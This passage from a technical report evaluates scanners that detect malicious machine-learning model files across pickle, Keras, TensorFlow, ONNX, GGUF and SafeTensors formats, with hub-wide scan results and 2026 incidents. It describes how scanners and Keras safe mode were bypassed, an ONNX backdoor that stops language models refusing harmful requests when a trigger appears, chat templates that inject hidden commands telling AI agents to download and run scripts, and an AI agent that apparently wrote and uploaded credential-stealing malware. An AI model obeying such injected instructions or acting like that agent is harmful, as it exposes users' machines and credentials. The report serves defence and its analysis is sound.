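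The weights-only mode blocked the 39 replaced-class files only because they happened to end in a way that it rejects for other reasons. After the researchers changed where they inserted the attack, the mode blocked none.

ModelTracer caught 89% of the files, a far higher share than in PickleBall's collection, but it again missed attacks that only read a file and print its contents. It was helped by having the extra packages available. ModelShield missed five attacks in PickleBall's collection because such packages were unavailable.

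Pradhan and colleagues also tried versions of the attacks that behave differently in a virtual machine. When they combined this technique with the replaced class, only one of the ten scanners, Fickling, flagged the file.

### Whether the model file is the right place to look

It is debatable whether a model scanner should have to catch these files, because each one is harmless until the user installs something else. An attacker who can persuade someone to install a malicious package hardly needs a model, since the package can run code itself. DITTO and ModelShield both assume that nobody has tampered with the machine-learning framework before the model loads. From this point of view, the replaced class is a package security problem, and the useful thing to check is the list of packages the user is told to install.

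I think this objection is right about the replaced class but much weaker for the other two types.

The public packages in the first type are ordinary tools for running commands, so checking the package would probably find nothing wrong. The model file contains the import, the call and the command. In the second type, the script runs whatever text the model file passes to it, so the evidence is again partly in the model file. A scanner or loader with an allowlist catches both types without any information about the package or the script.

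It is uncertain how often users would go along with such an attack. Pradhan and colleagues found a requirements file, which lists packages to install, in 31 (about 1%) of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, but a model's description can also tell people what to install. The first two types work only if somebody has switched off the weights-only mode. Some libraries do this for their users, including flair and, according to Liu and colleagues, NeMo. The replaced-class attack works with the mode on, so it is the most worrying of the three for an organisation that relies on PyTorch's defaults.

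Pradhan and colleagues propose a check for the replaced class. Before loading, the loader checks where Python's built-in modules came from and stops if any came from the folder for third-party packages. With this check, the weights-only mode blocked all 3,000 malicious files, and its false alarms stayed at 54.

That result was close to guaranteed, because the check examines the machine rather than the model. On a machine with the replaced class, it would presumably also block harmless models that use the class. This is reasonable for a safety check, but it has to run on the computer where the model will be loaded, because it would block nothing on a central scanning server that never installed the attacker's package.

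### Which families some tool has caught

When choosing a scanner, it is more useful to know whether any tool has a demonstrated detection for each attack family than to have a list of attacks that scanners miss. A demonstrated detection is a published, repeatable test in which the tool caught the family and the testers reported its false positives. False positives matter because a tool that flags 94% of harmless files, as Fickling did, will catch most attacks that it can read, but an organisation could get the same protection by banning pickle.

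The table gives the most useful demonstrated detection for each family, with a second one where it points to a different fix.

| Family | Tool and result | Study | Harmless files flagged | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted function | Weights-only mode, 57 of 57 | Pradhan and colleagues | 54 of 3,000 | An allowlist closes the family; a denylist entry stops one function |
| Substituted function | ModelShield, 15 of 15 | Ali and Case | 0 of 252 | Watching behaviour closes the family for attacks that run during the scan |
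| Unopened packaging | DITTO, 7 of 7 | Qin and colleagues | About 7 of 959 | Unpacking with the real loader closes the family; new unpacking code adds one format |
| Scanner error | PickleScan 1.0.4, 1 of 1 | Ali and Case | 16 of 252 | A repair removes one error; blocking unfinished scans covers any error the scanner reports |
| State-dependent target | DITTO, 2 of 2 | Qin and colleagues | About 7 of 959 | Tracking the pickle machine's state closes the family |
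| Outside code, package or script | Weights-only mode, 2,000 of 2,000 | Pradhan and colleagues | 54 of 3,000 | An allowlist closes these two types |
| Outside code, replaced class | Weights-only mode with the added check, 1,000 of 1,000 | Pradhan and colleagues | 54 of 3,000 | A check of the machine that loads the model |

The false-positive figures come from three different sets of harmless files, so they cannot be used to rank the tools. Most of the detections also come from teams testing a tool or added check they built themselves. The main exceptions are the results for PickleScan and the unmodified weights-only mode, which other people maintain.

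ModelShield's perfect score needs a further qualification because Ali and Case gave every pickle sample the same harmful action, reading a private SSH key, so that there would be something to observe. This suits a dynamic scanner but seems to conflict with their statement that ModelShield does not flag reading a sensitive file on its own. Their list of patterns includes one for access to credentials, which probably explains the detections. The test shows that disguising an attack does not hide its behaviour from ModelShield, but not that ModelShield would recognise every behaviour an attacker might choose.

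Each test also covered only one family of techniques at a time. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can put a substituted function inside packaging that scanners do open, such as PyTorch's ordinary ZIP archive. The scanner then reaches the pickle but finds no names that are on its denylist. A vendor's announcement that its scanner now reads a particular format is therefore worth less if the scanner still relies on a denylist to check the contents.

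## Attacks in formats other than pickle

An organisation that bans pickle avoids the attacks described so far, but it still has to decide which other formats to accept. Some can run code when a model loads or makes a prediction, and others let an attacker change what the model does. According to Chhabria's March 2026 comparison of scanners, ModelAudit reads Keras, TensorFlow SavedModel, TensorFlow Lite, ONNX, GGUF and SafeTensors files, ModelScan reads only the first two, and PickleScan and Fickling read none of them. The security company JFrog, whose scanner Hugging Face also uses, lists file types for all six formats in its documentation.

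A tool that reads a format may still miss attacks in it, and the evidence on this is limited. *Beyond F1* tested only pickles and PyTorch files, and the three labelled collections from Hugging Face also centre on pickle. Most of the tests below used no more than a dozen files.

### Keras

A model in the current .keras format is a ZIP archive with a JSON file that describes the layers. Most layers are built into Keras, but a Lambda layer wraps a Python function written by the model's author, which the file stores in compiled form. Authors use Lambda layers for small calculations, but the function can do anything Python can. The older H5 format can also hold Lambda layers.

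Safe mode, which Keras introduced in version 2.13 and turns on by default, refuses to load this stored code. Digregorio and colleagues found three ways around it in 2025:

- The JSON file could name a function from outside Keras as if it were a layer, and Keras would import and call it. Version 3.9 restricted imports to a list of trusted modules.
- A file could still use Keras's own internal functions to switch safe mode off. Keras responded with further checks and a denylist.
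- The H5 loader ignored safe mode without warning the user. Version 3.11.3 fixed this.

OSV's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes a layer type in Keras 3.13.0 that could load an attacker's TensorFlow model even in safe mode. The attacker's code would run when the user asked for a prediction. Red Hat's *Bug 2496942 (CVE-2026-12481)* (2026) reports that Keras 3.14.0 failed to block Lambda code when a program rebuilt a layer directly from its configuration without setting safe mode.

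Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that it no longer treats Keras's safe mode as a security boundary, though the Keras team might disagree. Users seem to trust it more than the security team does. In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on. Fixes also reach users slowly. After version 3.9 came out, Keras releases from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones.

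A scanner should therefore check what a Lambda function does, every function and class named in the JSON file, and any reference to a second model elsewhere. It should run the same checks on H5 files. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* lists checks for Lambda layers, custom objects, suspicious text in the configuration, and Python files or programs packed into the archive.

Digregorio and colleagues tested Hugging Face's scanners on Keras files several weeks after the first vulnerabilities became public. They also uploaded two attacks on Skops, the other library in which they had found flaws.

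| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no Lambda layer (.keras and H5) | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Harmless Lambda layer (.keras and H5) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer (.keras) | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer (H5) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Function from outside Keras (.keras) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
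| Keras functions that switch off safe mode (.keras) | Suspicious | Never finished | None |
| Two attacks on Skops (.skops) | No issue | Not a model | Safe |

JFrog flagged every ordinary Lambda layer, harmless or malicious, so flagging the malicious ones doesn't show that it can distinguish them from harmless ones. Protect AI did worse on these files because it warned about both harmless Lambda layers and missed the malicious one in the .keras file.

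Hugging Face shows the most severe label from any scanner. By that method, it marked three of the four malicious Keras files unsafe, along with two of the four harmless ones. A simple rule that rejected any Keras file with a Lambda layer would have done equally well, although it would have caught a different set of three malicious files. An organisation whose models do not need Lambda layers can adopt that rule without losing anything it needs, and then use a scanner mainly to check the names in the JSON file.

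The Skops result is more worrying, because Hugging Face labelled both attacks "Safe" although none of its scanners supported the format. ModelAudit has rules for the known Skops vulnerabilities and also looks for files from versions before 0.12.0. This check gives limited protection, because whoever makes the file controls its version number, and the flaw lies in the copy of Skops that loads the file. An organisation learns more by checking its own installed version of Skops, which should be at least 0.13.0, the release that fixed the last of the three flaws Digregorio and colleagues found.

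Dynamic scans of Keras models also depend on which version of Keras is installed. Ali and Case equipped ModelShield with Keras 3.5.0, so an attack that needs a later release might do nothing during the scan. Their published tests of evasion techniques include no Keras attacks.

### TensorFlow SavedModel

A TensorFlow SavedModel is a folder containing weights and a computation graph, which lists the model's operations and how their results feed into one another. Most operations do arithmetic, but some read or write files or send data over a network. TensorFlow includes these for tasks such as loading data and saving progress. An attacker can put these operations in a model without exploiting any bug, so no update will remove the risk, and TensorFlow's developers warn against loading untrusted models.

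Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, found 1,083 functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0 that a saved model can contain. They used 20 of them to build four attacks, which leak a file, expose the user's IP address, run code and give the attacker shell access. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan detected none of the four.

A denylist works poorly here because an operation's name may not reveal everything it can do. In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2025), Nabeel and Starov of Palo Alto Networks explain that scanners readily detect the standard operations for reading and writing files, but some operations meant for debugging or printing can also write a file or send data.

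Ali and Case later ran the same four attacks against newer scanners. PickleScan and Fickling cannot read the format. The other two static scanners raised warnings, but for reasons that had little to do with the attacks.

| Attack | ModelScan 0.8.8 | ModelAudit 0.2.45 | Behaviour that ModelShield recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| File leak | Warned about remote-call operations | Warned about operations that save or restore weights | Read a private SSH key and sent data to an outside address |
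| IP exposure | No warning | Same warning | Collected system details and sent data to an outside address |
| Code execution | No warning | Same warning | Wrote a script to a temporary folder |
| Shell access | Warned about remote-call operations | Same warning | Wrote SSH login keys and connected to an outside address |

Ali and Case counted none of the warnings from ModelScan or ModelAudit as detections, because both tools gave identical warnings on harmless models with the same operations. That decision was clearly right for ModelAudit, since anyone who acted on its warning would reject a large share of harmless models.

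The decision is more debatable for ModelScan. Few models that people download to make predictions should need to call another computer, so a company could probably block these operations without losing much. But Ali and Case do not report how many harmless models contain them, which a company would need to know. Even with these operations blocked, two of the four attacks would get through.

ModelShield, which runs each model on an artificial input, caught all four attacks. Every attack acted only when the model made a prediction, so a dynamic scan that stopped after loading would have missed them all.

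Four attacks from one research team are a small test. The 252 harmless files on which ModelShield raised no false alarms were pickle-based, so they do not give a false-positive rate for SavedModels. Some of the recorded evidence is also ambiguous. ModelShield reported the IP exposure attack as theft of hardware information because the model read the processor's details and then sent data out. Ali and Case note elsewhere that harmless software reads the same details to detect hardware. The outside connection is therefore better evidence, but a harmless model that fetched a file while making a prediction might look similar.

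A static scanner would work better if it examined each operation's inputs as well as its name. As Ali and Case describe it, Zhu and colleagues propose reading the graph and checking details such as file paths and network addresses. These details can distinguish an operation that opens a word list supplied with the model, which is normal, from one that opens a private key. Nabeel and Starov propose that a language model review any file that has passed a conventional scan, much as DITTO does for pickles.

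### TensorFlow Lite

TensorFlow Lite (.tflite) is a compact format for phones and other small devices. It has a limited set of operations, so a typical file can do little except calculate. Promptfoo describes two exceptions. A model can use custom operators, whose code has to come from the app that runs the model, or the Flex delegate, an add-on that gives it access to the full TensorFlow runtime.

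The danger depends partly on the app, because a file that contains a TensorFlow operation for writing to disk cannot run it in an app without the add-on that supports it. A scanner should list every operator outside the standard set so that the organisation can compare the list with what its app supports. An allowlist works well because most apps need few or no unusual operators.

The published evidence is a single TensorFlow Lite model, which Chhabria found on Hugging Face. It had four operators that could read files, write files, print data and run Python. ModelAudit gave four critical warnings. VirusTotal, JFrog and ClamAV reported no issue, and neither PickleScan nor ModelScan can read the format. JFrog's documentation lists .tflite as supported, so JFrog appears to have scanned the file and missed the attack, unless Hugging Face was running a different version of the scanner.

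Chhabria works for ModelAudit's maker, and the repository's name suggests that somebody uploaded the file as a demonstration. Developers can legitimately use the Flex delegate when a model needs an operation that TensorFlow Lite lacks. The comparison included no harmless models that use the delegate, so ModelAudit's false-positive rate on them remains unknown.

### ONNX

ONNX is a format for moving models between frameworks. Like a SavedModel, it stores a computation graph, but the operations come from a limited, predefined set, so Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution unlikely. The main exceptions are custom operators, which rely on outside libraries, and references to data stored in other files, which an attacker might point at private files on the user's computer.

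ModelAudit checks for both, and for arrays whose size does not match the file. These checks can flag harmless models, because large ONNX models often keep their weights in a separate file. Chhabria reports that references to such files triggered false alarms during ModelAudit's development until the team adjusted the rules.

An attacker can also use ordinary ONNX operations to change the model's answers. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added a backdoor (hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger activates) to two small language models. When the trigger phrase appeared in a prompt, the added operations changed the model's internal values to stop it refusing harmful requests. On a standard set of harmful prompts, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 mini and from 0% to 70% for Llama 3.2 3B.

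Users would have little chance of noticing the attack. Responses took about 5 milliseconds (1.2%) longer than the 400-millisecond baseline, and normal answers looked the same as before. Nothing in the file reads private data or starts a program, so a dynamic scanner such as ModelShield would have no harmful system call to detect. A denylist of operations would not help either, because harmless models use the same operations.

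Schulz and colleagues recommend comparing the graph with a trusted copy. A company can compute a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the whole graph and check it against one from the original publisher. A fingerprint of the weights alone can miss this attack, which can leave them unchanged. They also suggest a public registry of fingerprints for well-known models, and automatic comparisons whenever a company deploys a new copy. They did not test these defences or any scanner.

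Comparison works best when the file should be identical to the trusted one. ONNX files are often conversions of models first published in another format, and optimisation tools rearrange the graph to make it faster, so many harmless copies will differ from the original. A company can avoid most of this trouble by doing the conversion itself and keeping the result as its baseline. If the original publisher planted the backdoor, however, the fingerprints will still match.

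### GGUF

GGUF is a common format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file contains a header, descriptive metadata, a table of the model's arrays and the weights, in that order. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two places where attackers hid content in a campaign discovered in November 2026.

A chat template is a small program in a model file's metadata that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Promptfoo cites CVE-2024-34359, a flaw that let templates run code on the user's computer through llama-cpp-python, a Python library for running GGUF models. Düzgün explains that this attack does not work in runtimes written in C++, because they use a restricted template engine without Python behind it.

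A template can still do harm by adding text to the conversation that the user never sees. It might tell the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to copy, or tell an AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün reports that Fogel and colleagues tested such templates on 18 models and four runtimes in 2026, including templates that stayed dormant until a trigger phrase appeared.

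These instructions are hard to catch with a list of dangerous functions, because every chat template adds text. ModelAudit looks for templates that try to run code or reach restricted variables, but a template that adds a harmful sentence in plain English might do neither. It is more dependable to compare the template with the one the original developer published and have someone read any differences, which is practical because templates are short.

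The second hiding place is the end of the file. GGUF runtimes read only the parts that the header points to, so an attacker can attach a program after the last array without affecting the model. The program does nothing until something else extracts and starts it, such as a command that the chat template makes the model print.

A scanner can find extra data with simple arithmetic:

expected end of file = start of the weights section + end of the last array within it

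Any data after the last array in a GGUF file, apart from a little padding, is suspicious. The scanner should calculate where that array ends instead of looking for recognisable malware, because Düzgün found that compression hid a program placed there from antivirus engines, and that checks limited to the last few kilobytes also missed it. Promptfoo's list of GGUF checks covers the header, metadata and arrays, but not data after the last array.

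Düzgün's open-source tool, gguf-radar, checks both places without running the model. It can also rebuild a clean file with the same weights, which could be more useful than a warning when a company needs that particular model. The evidence that it works comes from Düzgün, so a company should first test it on its own GGUF files and count the false alarms.

### SafeTensors

SafeTensors files contain nothing to execute. The format also blocks the trick of attaching a program to a model file because, as Düzgün points out, the loader refuses a file whose declared arrays do not fill it exactly.

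A scanner has fairly little to check. ModelAudit confirms that the header is valid, that the arrays lie next to each other in the file, and that the metadata contains no unusually large or encoded sections. These checks mainly protect against a flaw in the program that reads the file.

An attacker could still hide data in a model's weights. Düzgün cites *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that stored malware in the weights' least significant digits. As with extra data in a GGUF file, a separate program would have to extract and run the malware, so this is mostly a way to get malware past a file scanner.

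SafeTensors protects only the weights file. The chat template is usually a separate text file in the same folder, and it can add hidden instructions just as a GGUF template can. The folder also contains settings that tell a library how to build the model, and in 2026 researchers showed that these could lead to code execution.

### Configuration and code beside the weights

Hugging Face's *transformers* library reads a settings file called config.json before it builds a model. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) describes a flaw in every version before 5.3.0 that let an attacker run code through one internal setting in this file. According to Underhill's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (2026), the Pluto researchers who disclosed the flaw found that it worked without warning the user, even when the user had not agreed to run the repository's code. A repository with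 clean SafeTensors weights could therefore still be used to attack anyone who loaded the model.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, had several flaws with a similar effect. The library should run Python from a repository only if the user allows it, but the check was in the wrong place. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, it was part of the download function, so any way of loading a model that skipped the download also skipped the check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* covers all three vulnerability numbers:

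- CVE-2026-44513 includes three variants. One of them needed only a copy of the model already on the user's computer.
- CVE-2026-44827 arose because the loader looked for a code file under a name that the check did not recognise.
- CVE-2026-45804 exploited a gap of about 0.3 seconds between two download requests. The check examined the settings from the first request, and an attacker could change them before the second.

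Security firm Zafran found the flaws, and its report *Facehugger vulnerabilities in Hugging Face Diffusers open door to supply chain attacks* traces them all to this separation between checking the settings and loading the code. Hugging Face fixed them in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026.

The third flaw is especially hard for scanners to catch, because an attacker could put the malicious settings in place briefly and then restore the harmless ones. A scan of the repository before or after would find nothing wrong. A company can prevent this by downloading one fixed copy, scanning that copy and loading the model from it. This is safe only with an updated library, because in older versions loading from a local copy was one of the ways around the check.

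A clean scan of the weights does not rule out any of these flaws. ModelAudit checks configuration files for web addresses, file paths, commands and passwords, but no published test shows whether it would have caught the *transformers* flaw before the disclosure. Updating the libraries is the more reliable defence, so each loader's version belongs in the same inventory as the scanner's version.

Some models need Python files that still require a separate review, and Siddiq and colleagues show how to limit the work. They started with the files that libraries run automatically, such as those defining the model's structure or preparing its text, and then traced which other scripts these files use. Many repositories also contain old or auxiliary scripts that never run during loading, so a reviewer can leave those until last.

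### Hidden behaviour in trained weights

A file scanner cannot rule out hidden behaviour in trained weights. A model trained to give bad answers after a particular phrase has the same file format, layers and operations as a clean version. The backdoor consists only of slightly different weights, and nobody knows what the weights in a clean version would have been.

ModelAudit includes a check that tries to detect backdoors in a model's weights. It looks for parts of the final layers whose weights are unusually large or very different from those of neighbouring parts, on the theory that a backdoor often leaves such traces. The check is off by default for large language models, whose weights naturally vary more. Promptfoo, which develops ModelAudit, gives no detection or false-positive rate for the check, and an attacker who trained the backdoor with only small changes to the weights might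 leave no outliers.

Other tests examine the model while it runs. Testers can send it many prompts and look for bad answers, search for an input that suddenly changes its behaviour, or train a classifier to recognise signs of a backdoor in its internal activity. Researchers have used all three approaches to find backdoors that they or their colleagues had planted. By late 2026, none had become a general test that could show that an unfamiliar model has no backdoor, partly because testers do not know what kind of trigger or behaviour to look for.

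Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A five-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. Smarter searches can be far faster when the trigger leaves some trace, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a trigger.

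## Scans of whole hubs and attacks found in use

An organisation choosing a scanner also needs to know how often it is likely to meet a malicious model. Three teams have investigated this by scanning public hubs in bulk.

Zhao and colleagues ran the first of these scans in 2024, using a scanner called MalHug. They worked with Ant Group, a financial technology company that ran its own mirror of Hugging Face. MalHug extracted the code from each model file, traced how data moved through it, and compared the result with patterns typical of attacks. In a little over three months, it found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 and 9 malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets. At the time, Hugging Face's library ran a dataset's loading script by default.

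Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 came from Hugging Face, 30,000 from Alibaba's hub ModelScope, and 10,000 from Kaggle. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Ali and Case kept it running on Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more among another 224,164 models.

Düzgün, whose security project is called Malspark, scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones.

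| Scan | Scanned | Malicious | Per 100,000 | What the tool could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, 2024 | 705,000 models | 91 | 13 | Code in pickle and its relatives, and in Keras H5 Lambda layers |
| ModelShield, spring 2026 | 145,000 models | 41 | 28 | Harmful behaviour on Linux, in 36 formats that do not include GGUF |
| ModelShield, to August 2026 | 224,164 models | 105 | 47 | The same |
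| Malspark, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | 5 | 0.15 | Tampered chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files |

### Why the rates differ so much

The highest rate in the table is about 300 times the lowest, but that is very weak evidence that Hugging Face became more or less dangerous, because the tools looked for different things. Zhao and colleagues regarded GGUF as secure and did not examine it, and ModelShield does not support the format, so neither scan could have found any of the five that Malspark found. Malspark's count includes no pickles. Most of the 3.27 million repositories probably contain no GGUF file, which lowers Malspark's rate further.

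The scans also differed in timing. ModelShield examined new uploads, sometimes within hours, while Malspark examined whatever was still online on one day, after Hugging Face had removed the attacks that others had reported.

Ali and Case call 146 finds malicious but describe only four as real-world malware. They count the others as attacks because of actions such as starting a program, but many were probably tests by security researchers. One model that Ali and Case confirmed as malicious while extending their list of patterns only ran a command that creates an empty file. The four malware cases are about 1 per 100,000 models, which is a better guide to the danger from criminals, although four cases are too few for a precise rate.

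Figures for flagged models are much higher. The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI had examined more than four million models on Hugging Face and identified about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1,300 flagged models per 100,000. Nobody has confirmed these warnings as attacks, and the difference between this figure and the ones in the table gives some idea of how many are false.

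### What other scanners made of ModelShield's finds

Ali and Case ran four static scanners on the 41 malicious models from spring 2026.

| Scanner | Plain pickle files caught (of 19) | Other files caught (of 22) | Total caught (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 3 | 9 | 12 (29%) |
| PickleScan | 9 | 14 | 23 (56%) |
| Fickling | 19 | 14 | 33 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 16 | 22 | 38 (93%) |

ModelScan and PickleScan did far worse here than on PickleBall's collection, where they caught 89% and 94% of the files, most of which earlier scanners had already found. Unusual packaging explains some of the new misses. But both scanners can open plain pickle files, and ModelScan still missed 16 of the 19 because the functions in those files were not on its denylist.

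Fickling flags nearly every import it can read, so its 80% mostly reflects how many of the files it could open. ModelAudit hung on all three files it missed, so a company that set a time limit and blocked unfinished scans would have stopped all 41 files with it. However, ModelAudit also flagged 36% of PickleBall's harmless files.

ModelShield scored 41 out of 41, but the collection consists of the models that ModelShield had found, so the score doesn't measure how many others it missed.

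To get a fairer figure, Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 models and inspected everything that any of them flagged. Eight models were malicious, and ModelShield caught five. Two of the three it missed crashed the framework before the attack could start, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing with it. This test has the opposite bias, since it leaves out any malicious model that no static scanner flagged. Five out of eight is more informative than 41 out of 41, but ModelShield's true detection rate remains unknown.

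The 41 models also show the value of running a model after loading it. In 19 of them, the harmful code started only when somebody used the model. DynaHug, which watches only the loading of PyTorch files, could have observed an attack in just five of the 41.

### How many alarms are real

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false. At least one of the four static scanners flagged 565 of the same 10,000 models, and 557 of those were harmless.

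Precision (the share of alarms that are real) = 8 / 565 = 1.4%

Someone checking the alarms would therefore find about one attack for every 70 models. If each check took half an hour, the 565 alarms would take about 280 hours.

At DITTO's false-positive rate on PickleBench (Qin), 0.7%, the 9,992 harmless models would produce about 70 false alarms:

8 / (8 + 70) = 10%

The checking would take about 39 hours instead of 280, but nine out of ten alarms would still be false. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.08%, one-ninth of DITTO's.

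Nobody has run DITTO on these models, so the calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The eight malicious models are the only ones. Any that no static scanner flagged would raise the share of real alarms somewhat.
- DITTO would catch all eight. It caught every malicious file in its makers' benchmark, and missing one or two here would hardly change the result.
- The 0.7% applies to all 10,000 models. Qin and colleagues measured it on pickle-based files only, and DITTO has no reason to flag a model without a pickle. If only a tenth of the 10,000 used pickle, DITTO would raise about 7 false alarms, and more than half its alarms would be real.
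- Each model is a single file. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files in 929 repositories, or about ten in each. If errors on separate files were independent, a rate of 0.7% per file would become nearly 7% per repository. Files in one repository tend to resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower.

The third assumption is probably the least accurate. Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless files it finished in the same benchmark, so if most of the 10,000 models had been readable pickles, the static scanners would have raised thousands of alarms instead of 565. The gap between DITTO and the static scanners may therefore be even larger than in these figures, but only a test on the same models could confirm this.

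The rate of eight in 10,000 is also uncertain, because an estimate based on so few attacks could easily be off by a factor of two. Organisations tend to download well-known models, so they will probably meet fewer attacks, and an even smaller share of their alarms will probably be real. Qin and colleagues found no attack among the 706 popular files they inspected.

### Hugging Face's scanners and labels

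People who download from Hugging Face already get the results of several scanners, which the hub shows beside each file:

- A general malware scanner checks every file each time someone changes a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page. This is the antivirus program ClamAV, and Cisco, which maintains it, has since added checks for dangerous code in .pt and .pkl files.
- The pickle scan, based on PickleScan, lists the imports in each pickle file and labels the file accordingly.
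- Protect AI's commercial scanner, Guardian, has covered the hub since Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* partnership began in October 2024. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Guardian says that it also draws on reports from people who hunt for vulnerabilities in return for rewards.
- JFrog's scanner analyses code that it finds inside a model. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog gives the reason, which is that such code is often harmless.
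- VirusTotal's results have appeared on file pages, with a link to the full report, since VirusTotal (2025) announced the arrangement in October of that year.

The combined scanners cover more formats than any one tool, but the overall label is the most severe verdict any scanner gives, so each additional scanner can also add false alarms.

The pickle scan has the best evidence on how reliable its labels are. The table shows its results for the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in popular new repositories.

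| Label | Files | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61% | The scan found only imports on its allowlist |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31% | At least one import is on neither list |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% | At least one import is on the denylist |
| No result | 685 | 7% | The hub had no valid verdict |

Since all 21 "unsafe" files were harmless, someone downloading a popular model can treat the label as a reason to check the import rather than as proof of an attack. The finding probably does not apply to obscure repositories. An attacker's new account rarely gets 1,000 downloads a month, so the sample left out most of the repositories where an "unsafe" label is likely to be right.

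"No result" is easy to mistake for a clean result. The 685 files with no result here were harmless, but a file whose packaging defeated the scanner would look the same on the website. Qin and colleagues did not inspect the files labelled "safe" or "caution", so their study can't show how many attacks those labels miss.

Attackers can also see a hub's scan labels, so they can upload a file, read the verdicts and try again until the warnings disappear. This testing is less useful against a company that scans its downloads with a different tool or stricter settings. The company's own scan also covers models loaded from Python code by engineers who may never open the web page where the labels appear.

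### The Malspark campaign

The five repositories that Düzgün found came from two accounts. The account Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" language models with a Windows trojan hidden at the end of each file. The account timdedid uploaded three models whose chat templates contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. Together, the repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November.

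Düzgün's headline overstates these downloads as more than 2,400 victims. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and some are probably automated. Another malicious model already had 126 downloads when Ali and Case caught it within an hour of its upload. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads to the two Mir2k models, whose chat templates did not prompt users to run the trojan until 26 November. Anyone who had downloaded them earlier had the trojan on disk but no instruction to start it. The timdedid models had the other 482 downloads and were dangerous only to people who gave an AI agent permission to run commands.

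The delay also matters to organisations that approve a model once. A reviewer who read the Mir2k templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, but an engineer who downloaded the same repository two days later would have received the armed version. This is another reason to approve and load one fixed copy. A check for extra data at the end of the file would have caught both models before the change.

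Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, by which time downloads had reached 2,807, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (2026). KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the malicious files still available that day from Ollama, a popular program and library for running models locally, where it had 173 downloads. The file's digital fingerprint matched the one that Düzgün had published. Companies can search their own machines for such fingerprints, since a takedown does not remove copies already downloaded.

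### Attacks outside the model file

The most downloaded attack of 2026 in these reports was in a Python script beside a model, not in the model file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes malicious code that the security company found on 7 May in a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. The script fetched a program that steals information from Windows computers, but users had to run the script themselves. The repository was among the hub's top trending projects and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, about 80 times as many as Malspark's five combined.

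ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a more elaborate case, which JFrog's researchers found on 24 November. A new account published a fake version of a small Llama language model whose files were a program for stealing credentials. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent built for cyberattacks and running on GPT-5.4, had written, uploaded and tested the program. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

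The first repository offered three routes to the same theft:

- Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which runs only if the user agrees to trust code from the repository.
- Two pickle files contained the same program. PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks them.
- Its chat template tried to break out of the template engine. The *transformers* library renders templates in a restricted environment that stops this, but some servers that run models do not.

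The program collected passwords and access keys from the computer that loaded the model, then uploaded them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that allows all traffic to Hugging Face would not have stopped this. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from the hub but not upload to it.

The agent's own computer was the first to run the program. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model and published its own API key, database password and task list. The task list showed that the agent was also running a phishing server.

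Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model. It contained configuration and code but no weights, so the pickle scan had no pickle file to examine and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the attacker had received anyone else's credentials.

The case is weak evidence of how much harm such agents do, since it has no known victim and the agent exposed itself, but it is better evidence of how quickly they can change methods. A single account tried pickle files, a chat template, nine malformed test repositories and a model without weights within a few hours. The attacker had already moved to a version that drew no warning by the time anyone could have updated a denylist.

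Comparing the claimed size with the actual size would have helped with the second model. Its name indicated seven billion parameters, but the repository had no file that could hold them. One reverse-shell model that ModelShield caught in March had a 10-kilobyte weights file, but the model it was presented as needs about 300 megabytes. Small files are sometimes legitimate, because people also share add-ons that adjust an existing model, but this check takes almost no time and does not depend on a list of dangerous functions.

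## Choosing a scanner and testing it before adoption

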